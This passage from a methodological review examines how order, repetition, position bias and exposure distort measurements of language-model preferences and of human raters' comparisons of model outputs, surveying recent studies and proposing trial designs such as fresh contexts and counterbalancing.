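A more direct way to test the influence of an earlier answer is to hide it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked Gemma 3 12B which of two numbers was a city's latitude. A second prompt repeated the exchange, with the model's first answer either shown or replaced with "xx", and asked for a final answer. It also mentioned invented advice, attributed to another model, that agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was hidden as well.

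Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when the prompt showed its first answer and in 32.5% when it did not. When the advice contradicted the first answer, these rates were 39% and 85%. When the prompt showed the first answer but hid the advice, Gemma never changed its answer. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their first answers more often when the prompt showed them.

One explanation is that the model copies the visible answer without reconsidering the question. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma say which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right. In some trials they replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer in 74.5% of trials but its own correct answer in only 8.8%, so it must have taken the question into account.

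The effect also depended on whose answer it appeared to be. When the prompt attributed the first answer to another model, Gemma chose a different answer in 33.2% of trials if the first was visible and 31.3% if it was hidden, a difference that was not significant. Seeing the answer no longer made Gemma more likely to keep it. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the original effect to a drive for self-consistency. The experiment supports the claim that ownership matters, but a model might also keep an answer labelled as its own because people in its training data stand by theirs.

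The thirty-turn experiment by Vo and colleagues seems to show the reverse, since GPT-4o moved away from its favourite answers when it could see them. The instructions may explain the difference. Vo and colleagues asked the question again, which can imply that the asker wants a different answer. Kumaran and colleagues asked for a final answer and told the model it could change its original one. The experiments also used different questions, so the instructions may not be the only reason.

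### Copying and habituation produce opposite errors

Habituation depends on the item being repeated, but copying makes a model more likely to repeat an earlier answer even when the items are new. If one option appears repeatedly in a preference test, these two processes can produce opposite results even when the model has no preference.

Suppose a model likes every task equally, and a tester wants to know how much it likes explaining magnets. The tester runs six trials in one conversation, each offering the magnet task and a different new task. If the model habituates, each appearance multiplies the appeal of the magnet task by 0.8, while every new task has its full appeal. If the model copies, it has an 80% chance of choosing the magnet task again after choosing it on the previous trial. Otherwise the chance is 50%, because the task it chose last time is no longer on offer. The table shows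 the model's chance of choosing the magnet task on each trial.

| Trial | Habituation | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 44% | 65% |
| 3 | 39% | 70% |
| 4 | 34% | 71% |
| 5 | 29% | 71% |
| 6 | 25% | 71% |
| Average | 37% | 66% |

The tester would conclude that the first model dislikes explaining magnets and the second enjoys it. If a single model behaved in both ways, the errors could cancel out, so an average near 50% would not show that the history had no effect.

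A model might also repeat the letter it gave in earlier answers rather than the task it chose. If the magnet task is always option A, a habit of answering "A" will look like a preference for that task. If the tester randomises the positions, the habit favours neither task on average, but it still pulls the results towards 50% and can hide a real preference.

To separate habituation from copying, a tester can use Kumaran and colleagues' method of blanking out the model's earlier answers while leaving the questions in the conversation. A decline due to habituation should remain, because the model would still read about the magnet task six times, but a rise due to copying should disappear, because the model could no longer see its earlier choices.

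## Checking published tests of model preferences for order and exposure effects

A reader of a published study should first check whether every trial started in a fresh context. Fresh contexts rule out habituation and copying within a test, as long as the model's weights are fixed.

Fresh contexts don't prevent every error, so three other parts of a test's design also need checking. If the researchers used only one order of each pair, a position bias can look like a preference. If some items appeared more often than others, this only makes some scores more precise when contexts are fresh, but it gives the items unequal exposure in a shared conversation. If the model couldn't decline to choose, it had to pick a winner even if it was indifferent.

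### The design of *AI Revealed Preferences*

Wang and colleagues had 20 models choose between questions to answer, between jobs to start, and between a short and a long version of the same task. The questions came from Quora, with 20 in each of nine categories. Wang and colleagues added 20 "leisure" questions by letting models write about anything they liked, then having a language model devise questions that would lead to similar essays. The jobs came from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of work tasks from 44 occupations.

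Nearly every model liked the leisure questions best. Among the jobs, models favoured professional, scientific and technical services and ranked real estate last. Wang and colleagues also estimated how much each feature of a question changed its appeal. The table converts their Elo figures, pooled across the models, into the chance that a question with a given feature is chosen over an otherwise identical question without it.

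| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | Chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| A very helpful answer is possible | +204 | 76% |
| An answer carries a high risk of harm | −120 | 33% |
| An honest answer would be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| The question is obscene | −463 | 7% |

Wang and colleagues do not state outright that each trial had a fresh context, but their prompts strongly suggest it, since each is self-contained and refers to no earlier trial. Running all 900 question trials in one conversation would also have been impractical. At 500 tokens per trial, the conversation would have reached 450,000 tokens, far more than some of the 20 models can process. A few trials could still have shared a shorter conversation, which readers can check in the public code.

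The questions also appeared equally often. Wang and colleagues numbered the questions in each category and paired each one only with the same-numbered question in every other category, so each question appeared in nine pairs. They paired jobs the same way, so each job appeared in eight pairs.

Exposure in training is harder to rule out. The Quora questions come from a dataset released in 2017, which many of the models may have processed in training. The leisure questions were new, and they were the only ones a model had written. Their lead could therefore come partly from their novelty or style, as well as their topics. New model-written questions in the other nine categories would make the comparison fairer.

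Because the prompts gave the model no way to decline, the result of a single pair could reflect either a firm preference or a guess. The totals for a category, which rest on 180 trials, can distinguish the two.

### What a position term corrects

Besides randomising the order of the options, Wang and colleagues added a position term, α, to the Bradley–Terry fit for the questions and jobs. On the Elo scale, the model becomes

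P(first option is chosen) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of first − score of second + α) / 400)).

A positive α adds points to the option listed first. The largest α was 964 points, for Llama 3.3 70B choosing between jobs. Suppose this model would choose job X over job Y 85% of the time if position had no effect, which corresponds to a lead of 300 points. With X listed second, the formula predicts that the model would choose it 2% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of 639 points towards the second job.

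Models that reasoned before answering had smaller biases, averaging about 100 points in either direction on both questions and jobs. The others averaged 230 points on questions and 417 on jobs.

The fit uses one α per model and type of choice, but the bias may also vary within a type. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second question by 284 points and the first job by 196, so its bias evidently depends on the material. If the bias also varies between pairs of questions, a single α removes only the average bias. The remaining variation still pulls the choices towards 50%, even with random order.

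Position bias also affects the finding that more capable models have fewer circular preferences, because Wang and colleagues counted them in the raw choices. When they left out the models with a bias of 200 points or more, the correlation between capability and circularity on questions weakened only from −0.67 to −0.60. For jobs, the correlation among the remaining 13 models was −0.25, which is not statistically significant.

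*Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) reused this forced choice to compare versions of one model. After the model was trained on documents that described AI users as exploitative, its preference for helping the user over a third party fell from 1.57 to 0.15. Because the test was the same for both versions, a position bias they shared would not explain the drop, but the training could have changed the bias.

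### Tedium aversion concerns repetition to come

In the remaining experiment, Wang and colleagues offered the model n or 2n items of the same task, such as 20 or 40 temperatures to convert. Three tasks were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words and writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). Each model made 150 choices per task. For each task, Wang and colleagues estimated how the chance of choosing the shorter version changed with the length of the output, then averaged it over a range of lengths. They calculated

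tedium aversion = average chance of choosing the shorter version of tedious tasks − the same average for creative tasks.

A model might choose the shorter version just to write less. It would then choose it equally often for both kinds of task, and the subtraction would give it a score of zero. Most models scored above zero.

In the tedium aversion experiment, the model chooses before it has converted any temperatures, so its choice shows a preference about upcoming work, not habituation to past repetition. To test for habituation, a researcher would have the model convert 80 temperatures and then choose between more conversions and a different task.

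The prompt included both lists in full, up to 240 items, so the model had processed many similar items before it chose. But both options were the same task, so if reading a long list of temperatures made converting them less appealing, it would do so for both.

Position bias is a more serious problem for the claim that tedium aversion grows with capability. The formula for this experiment has no position term, and if a model has position bias, randomising the order without such a term pulls the measured chance of choosing the shorter version towards 50%. Suppose a model with no position bias would choose the shorter tedious task 80% of the time and the shorter creative task 50% of the time, a gap of 30 points. A bias of 400 Elo points multiplies the odds of choosing the option in the favoured position by ten. The model would then choose the shorter tedious task 98% of the time in one position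 and 29% in the other, or 63% on average. The average for the creative task would stay at 50%, so the gap would shrink to 13 points.

If weaker models have larger position biases, as Wang and colleagues suggest for the jobs, their tedium aversion will look smaller than it is. Some of the apparent growth in tedium aversion with capability could then come from shrinking position bias. Shrinking bias probably does not explain all of the growth, because the correlation was strongest (0.83) among the nine models that always reason before answering, and reasoning models had fairly small biases in the other experiments.

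### How position bias depends on the options

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) studied position bias directly in *Fragile Preferences*. They had GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B choose the stronger of two job candidates, or the better of two paint colours for a child's room. They sorted the CVs and colours into four levels of quality and paired options from the same level, using both orders equally often. For the colours, they ran each order 50 times at each of three temperatures.

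The models favoured the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. Among the colours, Llama favoured the first option at the top three quality levels, GPT-4o mini at the top two and Claude only at the highest. Yin and colleagues suggest that a model compares each option with a standard formed in training, which helps a good first option and hurts a poor one. They did not test this explanation, and it does not readily account for why GPT-4o mini and Claude sometimes favoured the middle of three options.

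At temperature 0, GPT-4o mini chose the CV in the position it favoured in 93.6% of comparisons between candidates of the same gender, compared with 87.6% for Claude and 89.2% for Llama. Yin and colleagues had selected closely matched options, so these rates will be higher than in a typical test. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also found position bias mainly where the two options were close in value.

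This kind of bias could be a harmless way of breaking ties or could override a real preference. To distinguish these cases, Yin and colleagues compared answers at temperatures 0 and 1 and sorted preferences into three types.

| Type | Temperature 0, both orders | Temperature 1, both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | The same option wins in both orders | That option wins more than half the time |
| Fragile | The position decides | One option wins more than half the time |
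| Indifferent | The position decides | Each option wins half the time |

Their worked example shows how a fragile preference arises. A model values option A at 5 and option B at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. At temperature 0, it chooses A when A comes first, by 5.2 to 5.1, even though it values B more. At temperature 1, random noise of up to 0.4 in either direction sometimes outweighs the bonus, so B wins 87.5% of the time when it comes first and 37.5% when it comes second, an average of 62.5% across the two orders.

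At temperature 0, position determined the colour choices in all 12 combinations of model and quality level. At temperature 1, eight of the 12 showed a significant preference for one colour, where chance would produce about one at most. In one CV comparison, the model chose one candidate 1.5 times as often as the other. Position bias at temperature 0 can therefore make a model choose the option it would choose less often over many calls.

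### The same answer twice, and the same answer after a swap

Suppose a model always picks whichever option comes first. If a researcher sends a prompt ten times with A listed before B, the model picks A every time. With B listed first, it picks B every time. Its answers always agree when the prompt is repeated but never when the order is swapped. Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025) call agreement between repeats "repetition consistency" and agreement across both orders "permutation consistency", which for two options amounts to order consistency, in *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*.

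The colour choices at temperature 0 came very close to this extreme, since all three models chose the same position at least 98% of the time. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which compares models on political-science tasks, reports a milder gap. When the researchers repeated 493 identical requests, the JEV model picked the same winner 98.6% of the time, but swapping the options changed the winner in almost 9% of pairs. Checking only the repeats would have put the inconsistency at 1.4%.

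Vardasbi and colleagues sent each order of each pair 12 times to three unnamed models. In every dataset, at least one of the two orders produced the same answer all 12 times for at least 93% of pairs. But the share of pairs with the same answer in all 24 calls ranged from 24% to 80%, depending on the model and dataset. On one dataset, a model favoured the first option in 30% of pairs and the last in 33%, so its average position bias was close to zero even though only 37% of its choices were consistent. A single position term like the one in *AI Revealed Preferences* would have detected almost none of this bias.

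Testing each pair of options in both orders prevents position bias from creating a false winner, but it can make a model falsely appear indifferent. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave nine models 18 dilemmas, each 20 times in each order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times. Each option therefore won half the trials, as it would if the model had judged the two equal.

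Won and colleagues recommend reporting how often the letter a model picks most stays the same after the options are swapped. For Opus 4.8, it stayed the same on 61% of the dilemmas when they used the model through Anthropic's command-line program, 39% when they called it directly, and 22% when they called it directly with reasoning turned on. An indifferent model would keep the same letter on about 34% of the dilemmas by chance, so only the 61% figure is clear evidence that the model favors a letter regardless of which option it labels.

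False indifference can also distort comparisons between options if position decides more of the choices for some options than for others. In one case from *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B chose between product descriptions written by people and by models. Position decided 72% of the pairs that included Llama's own text, but 26% of the others. In the raw results, Llama therefore seemed to favour model-written text about 20 points less when it had written that text itself. Among pairs where it made the same choice in both orders, it favoured model-written text 2 points more when the text was its own.

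When a question has a correct answer, researchers can score position bias as a failure. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) counts an answer as correct only if the model gets it right in both orders, so random guessing scores 25% and always choosing the same position scores zero. A preference test has no correct answer, so it needs a separate count of the pairs for which the model's choice changes when the order is reversed.

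### An ideal self and a set of personas

In *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, Yazan (2026) had four models choose which of two qualities a future update should improve. Yazan paired each of 32 qualities with every other, so each appeared in 31 pairs, and ran each pair once in each order, with a fresh context for every question. The models could not choose "neither", but Yazan recorded refusals, which were very rare. Honesty came first, winning 84% of its comparisons on average, and pride came last with 10%.

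With fresh contexts, habituation cannot explain this ranking, although honesty came up 62 times in each version of the test.

Position bias was a larger problem. Swapping the options changed the winner in 46% of pairs for Claude Sonnet 5 and 44% for Qwen3.8 27B, compared with 19% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 20% for Gemma 4 31B. Yazan counted these pairs as ties, which keeps position from creating a false winner but pulls the scores towards 50%. All four models answered with reasoning turned off, which may have made the bias worse.

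Each order was tested with one call, so some of the changes could be due to chance. A model that answered at random would change its choice half the time. On Yazan's scale of position bias, where 0 means no bias and 1 means always choosing the same position, Claude scored 0.45. That is about as high as it could be with 46% of pairs changing, so nearly all the changes favoured the same position. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.07, so its changes went in both directions and may be mostly due to chance.

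In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) showed each item equally often while using far fewer pairs. They arranged 200 baby names in a random circle and compared each name only with its two neighbours, in both orders and with 50 wordings of the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever name came first 82% of the time, while the other four models did so 51% to 57% of the time.

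Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, gave two models pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and had them choose which task in each pair to complete. They randomised the order and fitted a score for each task. They do not specify in their description of the method whether each choice was a separate call or how often each task appeared, so two of the four questions remain open.

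Another result from Gilg and colleagues makes a large exposure effect unlikely. They trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts a task's score from the model's internal activity when it processes that task. For tasks the probe had not been trained on, its predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 in Gemma 3 27B and 0.94 in Qwen 3.5 122B. The probe could not have predicted the scores so well if they mostly reflected how often each task had appeared before, because a task's text does not include that information.

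The scores depended on the persona in the prompt. When Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to act as an evil character, its scores correlated slightly negatively (−0.15) with those of the ordinary assistant. A preference measured under one prompt may therefore not hold under another, even without any order or exposure effect.

### What happens when the model may decline

Researchers distinguish a stated preference, which a model reports, from a revealed preference, which they infer from its choices, but they disagree about what counts as a choice. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared models' general principles with their decisions in specific scenarios, such as one where the model controls a runaway trolley, and called the decisions revealed preferences. Wang and colleagues, whose models had to do the tasks they picked, object that the trolley is hypothetical and the model faces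 no consequence. Exposure effects depend on the context, not on what the model has to do afterwards, so neither kind of preference is safer from them.

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) used "revealed" in the broader sense. It had 24 models rank 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, by choosing between them in pairs. The models then chose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas, and those choices gave a second ranking of the values. One version required the model to pick a side, while the other also let it answer that the options were equal or that it depended.

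When models could decline to rank two values, they declined in 48% to 100% of comparisons. Mahajan and colleagues dropped those answers, and the ranking based on the remaining answers agreed better with the forced choices in the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Forcing a choice had evidently mixed firm preferences with weak ones. When models could also decline in the dilemmas, many rarely took a side, and the correlations fell to around zero or below. The same model can therefore seem consistent or inconsistent depending on which answers the researcher allows.

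The option to decline introduces another position problem. Mahajan and colleagues swapped the two values but always listed "equal" and "depends" last, so a model that favoured later options would look undecided. They also do not report swapping the two actions in the dilemmas. They argue that their rankings reflect genuine tendencies because identical runs at temperature 0 give very similar results, but this shows only repetition consistency, which a model that always chose the first action would also have.

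The answer format can change a model's stated preferences even when the options stay the same. The LessWrong post *do llms have stable preferences* reports that GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated tasks differently in free text than in a structured format.

### A test in which the trials share a history

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, let Claude models explore four virtual rooms, each with 20 letters on one theme. One room matched interests the model had stated earlier, and the others held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism. They deliberately gave the model a history by including up to 100 of its latest actions in every call, with shortened versions of its replies to the letters.

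Tagliabue and Dung randomised which theme went in which room and the order of the letters, so a preference for room 1 could not be mistaken for a preference for its theme. But the design let the model choose what to read, so its exposure to the themes was unequal. If it left a room after ten letters, it might have habituated to the theme or wanted to see the others, and if it stayed, it might have been copying its earlier actions. The agreement they found between stated interests and behaviour is still informative, but time spent in a room may reflect more than how much the model likes it.

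Of the studies in the table, only Yazan's explicitly rules out habituation between trials. Those by Wang et al., Yin et al. and Mahajan et al. also rule it out if each trial was a separate call, as their methods imply.

| Study | Fresh context? | Both orders? | Equal appearances? | Could the model decline? | Main problem that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, questions and jobs | Implied | Random order and a position term | Yes | No | Position bias that varies between pairs; exposure in training |
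| Wang and colleagues, tedium | Implied | Random order, no position term | Yes, equal trials per task | No | Position bias makes the aversion look smaller |
| Gilg and colleagues | Not specified | Random order | Not specified | Refusals tracked | Possible carry-over, though a large exposure effect is unlikely |
| Yazan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refusals recorded | Many ties caused by position bias |
| Mahajan and colleagues, values | Implied | Yes | Yes | In one version | Neutral answers always listed last |
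| Mahajan and colleagues, dilemmas | Implied | No swap reported | Not controlled | In one version | Position bias |
| Yin and colleagues | Implied | Yes | Yes | No | Closely matched options make position bias look larger than usual |
| Tagliabue and Dung | No | Random rooms and letters | No | Yes, by leaving the room | Habituation and copying |

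## When people compare model outputs again and again

Human raters remember earlier trials, so the classical confound applies to them directly. A rater may grow tired or bored during a session, get used to one model's style, or rate a new model higher or lower because it is unfamiliar.

### Tired and bored raters

Fatigue is easiest to detect when a task has correct answers. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses data from annotators who each labelled 200 images in a row. Their average accuracy was 94.9%, but one annotator was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then got much worse. Two others drifted more gradually and still passed the attention checks, so these checks can miss mild fatigue. The researchers chose these three because their accuracy changed, so the data show that drift happens but not how common it is.

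Signs of inattention are less direct when there is no correct answer. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) measured how often three annotators gave the same label several times in a row. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in the first batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last batches, and agreement between annotators fell most steeply in the later batches. The annotators may have stopped reading carefully, but a change in the texts could also lengthen the runs. If three labels are equally common, an attentive annotator will average 1.5 labels per run by chance. If one label fits 60% of the texts and the others fit 20% each, the average rises to 1.8.

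In a paired comparison, a tired rater who guesses moves the result towards 50%. Suppose alert raters choose model A over an older model 70% of the time. If they guess on 40% of trials, A wins only 62% of the time. This guessing weakens a real preference but does not create a false one, unless the order of trials favours one model. If model B is as good as A but is compared with the older model only late in the session, when raters are tired, A might score 70% and B 62%.

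Raters can also drift between sessions. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked which items from research papers they found annoying. One annotator's rate for recent papers rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in a second batch on another day. The rate stayed flat within each batch, so the rise does not look like gradual tiring. The researchers also repeated 80 items without telling the annotators, as a small direct test of whether a second reading makes an item more annoying. One annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, while the other changed two to "annoying" and none away. There was no clear effect, but nine changes are too few to rule out a modest one.

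### Becoming used to one model's style

The best evidence on familiarity comes from a randomised trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B to make versions that ranged from warm and friendly to cold and formal. They then assigned each of 2,028 British adults one version to talk to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Participants rated the model from 0 to 100 after each conversation.

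In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19. A developer who tested both styles for one day would have greatly overestimated how much more engaging regular users would find the warm one.

Kirk and colleagues attribute the decline to habituation, but that does not explain why ratings of the cold versions rose. Participants may instead have judged each conversation against what they had come to expect. Someone who talks only to a warm model may start to treat warmth as normal and give it an average score, and someone who talks only to a cold model may do the same with coldness. The two sets of ratings would then converge even if everyone still preferred the warm model by the same margin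 when offered both. Because each participant used only one version, the trial cannot distinguish a change in liking from a change in how people used the scale.

Kirk and colleagues note that the difference in helpfulness between warm and cold versions stayed stable, which they take as evidence that people tired only of the model's charm. But the two versions were almost equally helpful on average, so the difference had little room to shrink. Helpfulness ratings could also change with repetition, since they fell by 0.28 points per session for emotional conversations relative to political ones.

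Familiarity can also make people want more of something they enjoy less. After a month of conversations, users of warm versions scored 5.8 points higher than users of cold ones on intention to seek AI companionship. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the difference a month later was 1.3 points and not significant. Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them, so this comparison is only suggestive.

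Other experiments have measured whether contact with AI changes people's choice between AI and human company. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human later. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomised exposure more fully, assigning 1,400 American adults either to no conversations or to 12 conversations over three weeks with one of three kinds of AI. Each week, it measured their preference for AI over human advice.

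These designs come close to what a test of model preferences needs, but they do not compare one model with another. No published experiment appears to have randomly varied how often raters had seen a model's outputs before they compared it with another model, so there is little direct evidence for an exposure effect in such comparisons.

### The advantage and disadvantage of being new

Online companies have long seen users respond to a change because it is new. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most agreed that an effect's size often changes after the first few days, but its direction rarely reverses. For example, when Pinterest tested notification badges, the increase in daily users shrank from 7% to 2.5%.

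The experts disagreed about how often this matters for decisions. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests. Most of those tests were of changes to apps rather than to a chatbot's answers, and a fading effect matters more when two models are nearly tied.

A new model can also start at a disadvantage because people use it as they used the old one. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) considers users who have learned that a model writes difficult emails badly and have stopped asking for them. If a new model improves only on difficult emails, these users will not notice until they try one. Its ratings may then rise over several weeks even though the model has not changed.

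### Voters who become harder to please

Raters can also become used to AI in general. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one, a tie or "both are bad". All the votes were on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed.

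The share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair rose by an average of 1.7 percentage points a month. When the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, the share rose by 2.3 points a month. Newcomers' first recorded votes were also 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad" for each month later that they arrived.

Chen and colleagues think that better models raised people's standards. Newcomers were also harsh, which suggests that practice on the site is not the whole cause, but the data do not include what other AI systems people had used. A short-lived contrast effect probably does not explain the harshness, since people did not vote more harshly in the trial right after they saw a strong model.

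The choice between two answers was much more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner showed no trend, and the 95% interval for its change over seven months ran from −1.9 to +1.9 points. This supports asking people which answer is better rather than whether an answer is good enough. However, the share had fallen in 2023, when there were fewer votes. An average over many pairs can also hide opposite changes in individual pairs, and a typical voter had little chance to get used to any single model because 129 appeared over the period.

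Rising standards can still affect a win rate that counts "both are bad" as half a win for each model. If a model wins 60% of the trials in which voters pick a winner, its win rate is 58% when they pick one in 80% of trials, but 56% when they pick one in only 60%. Its lead shrinks even though voters who pick a winner still favour it by the same margin.

### When the same reply scores 10, 50 and 100

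Before attributing a change in ratings to exposure, a researcher has to know how much ratings vary anyway. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the human ratings developers use to train models often do not reflect real preferences. One of their examples comes from PRISM, a dataset in which people rated model replies on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" followed by a friendly greeting and an offer of help, three times and gave it scores of 10, 50 and 100.

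Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which one person had given different scores to the same reply from the same model to the same prompt. They judged 25 of these to be "non-attitudes", meaning answers from someone who had no real opinion. In another 14, they thought the person had formed an opinion on the spot and might form a different one next time.

The examples show that a single score can carry almost no information about a reply. Ghafouri and colleagues included only cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the examples do not show how often this happens. In a broader set of 683 pairs of similar items, each pair rated by one person, the scores differed by at least that much in 20% of pairs.

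The analysis also provides no evidence of an exposure effect, because it does not relate the scores to their order or to the number of earlier presentations. Boredom would lower later scores on average, growing liking would raise them, and random variation would move them up about as often as down.

Inconsistency can still bias the overall result. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The less consistent half of raters gave ratings 13 points lower on average, and removing very inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is more than random noise. But random answers would average about 50, so they would also lower the ratings if careful raters usually scored these prompts above 50.

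Paired comparisons are also noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days. They favoured the same answer 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, but only 58.6% of the time (17 of 29 cases) when they had called it slightly better. Because it is normal for many choices to change, an exposure effect would have to appear as a consistent shift in one direction.

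### An audit of the rater's state

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a way to look for such shifts. They focus on raters under sustained strain, whose emotions, attention and self-regulation may change as they work. They predict that these raters will favour replies that immediately acknowledge and validate feelings, especially in conversations about distress.

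Their evidence that strain occurs comes mainly from content moderation, where workers see violent and abusive material for long periods. They have no direct evidence that it changes the choices of people who compare model outputs. Their framework does not cover familiarity with a model, but its central formula applies to any shift in one direction:

observed share = share without the shift + f × δ.

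Here f is the fraction of judgments that the shift affects, and δ is the size of the shift in those judgments. If strain affects 20% of judgments and raises support for one kind of reply by 15 percentage points in them, overall support for that kind rises by 3 points. Collecting more judgments under the same conditions makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this 3-point shift.

Shared working conditions also reduce the information in the data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the judgments of people in the same group. Together they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The numbers are illustrative because no one has measured the correlation among preference raters.

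Developers often test a reward model on human choices that they held out from its training. This test would miss the bias if the same raters made both sets of choices, because both sets would contain the same shift. Suppose people who have grown tired of a chatty style choose it 45% of the time, while people new to it would choose it 55% of the time. A reward model that predicts 45% will match the rate in the tired raters' held-out choices. To detect the difference, the developer needs choices from people with a different history of exposure to the style.

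Preference datasets commonly include the time of each judgment, but they identify the rater less reliably and rarely list what that person saw before. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's most direct prediction is that a rater's preferences change as they see more distressing content. Testing it therefore requires data that only the companies hold.

### A new model falls from 55% to 50%

Suppose a new model wins 55% of votes in its first week and 50% in its fourth. With 400 independent votes each week, the difference has a standard error of 3.5 points, so the drop could easily be chance. With 4,000 votes each week, the standard error is 1.1 points and the drop needs another explanation.

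Fading novelty is one candidate. To test it, the developer needs to know how often each voter had already seen the model's answers. Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, describe a comparison that separates exposure from the calendar:

effect of exposure = result for long-standing users − result for new users in the same period.

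If people who have used the model since the first week choose it 48% of the time in the fourth week, while people who have just started choose it 55% of the time, the model's novelty has probably worn off for the first group. The two groups must be otherwise similar, which is more likely if the developer randomises when people get access. The developer also has to record who leaves, because if people who tire of the model stop using it, those who remain will make it look more popular than it is.

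A change in the mix of prompts could produce the same drop. Suppose the model wins 60% of votes on writing tasks and 45% on programming tasks throughout. If writing tasks fall from two-thirds of the prompts to one-third, the model's overall share of votes falls from 55% to 50%.

The model may even cause the change in what users ask for. In an example by Li, two models succeed on 90% of routine emails, but the new one succeeds on 70% of difficult emails and the old one on 30%. Because the new model's first email is more often excellent, its users more often ask for a difficult one next. The new model therefore has a lower success rate over two requests (81%, compared with 87% for the old model), although it is at least as good at both tasks.

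A change in who votes could explain the drop by the same arithmetic, if early adopters choose the model 60% of the time and everyone else chooses it 45% of the time. To compare the same people in both weeks, the developer needs identifiers that stay the same. That comparison can depend heavily on frequent users. In Chen and colleagues' data, identifiers that appeared over at least a month made up 6% of the total but accounted for 29% of the votes. The identifiers also came from network addresses, so one could represent several people.

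The new model may also have faced different opponents, which Bradley–Terry scores adjust for only approximately. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found that Chatbot Arena votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores predicted.

| Explanation | Record needed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Fading novelty | Each voter's earlier encounters with the model, and who stopped using it | Long-standing and new users in the same week |
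| Changed mix of prompts | The prompts, or detailed categories of them | The same kind of prompt in both weeks |
| Different voters | Identifiers that stay the same | The same people in both weeks |
| Different opponents | The name and version of both models in every vote | The same pair of models in both weeks |

Several of these changes can happen together, so the developer may want to hold prompts, voters and opponents all constant, which takes a large dataset. If only 200 of the 4,000 votes in each week meet all the conditions, the standard error of the difference rises to 5 points, as large as the drop.

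## Arranging the trials so that repetition cannot pass for preference

Separating an exposure effect from other changes after the trials takes a lot of data. It is easier to plan the trials so that the effect cannot arise. This works especially well for a language model, because a researcher can return it to its starting state before every trial.

### A fresh context for every trial

Running each trial in a fresh context prevents habituation, copying and any other carry-over between trials, as long as the weights are fixed and no saved memory enters the prompt. *AMEL* recommends this as the simplest fix for judge models, whose verdicts shift when earlier verdicts are in the context.

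Many developers save money by listing dozens of items in one prompt and asking for all the verdicts at once. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, found that each verdict in such a prompt depends on the other items and on where the item appears among them. They recommend grading ambiguous items one per prompt and reusing the saved results for the shared instructions, which avoids most of the extra cost.

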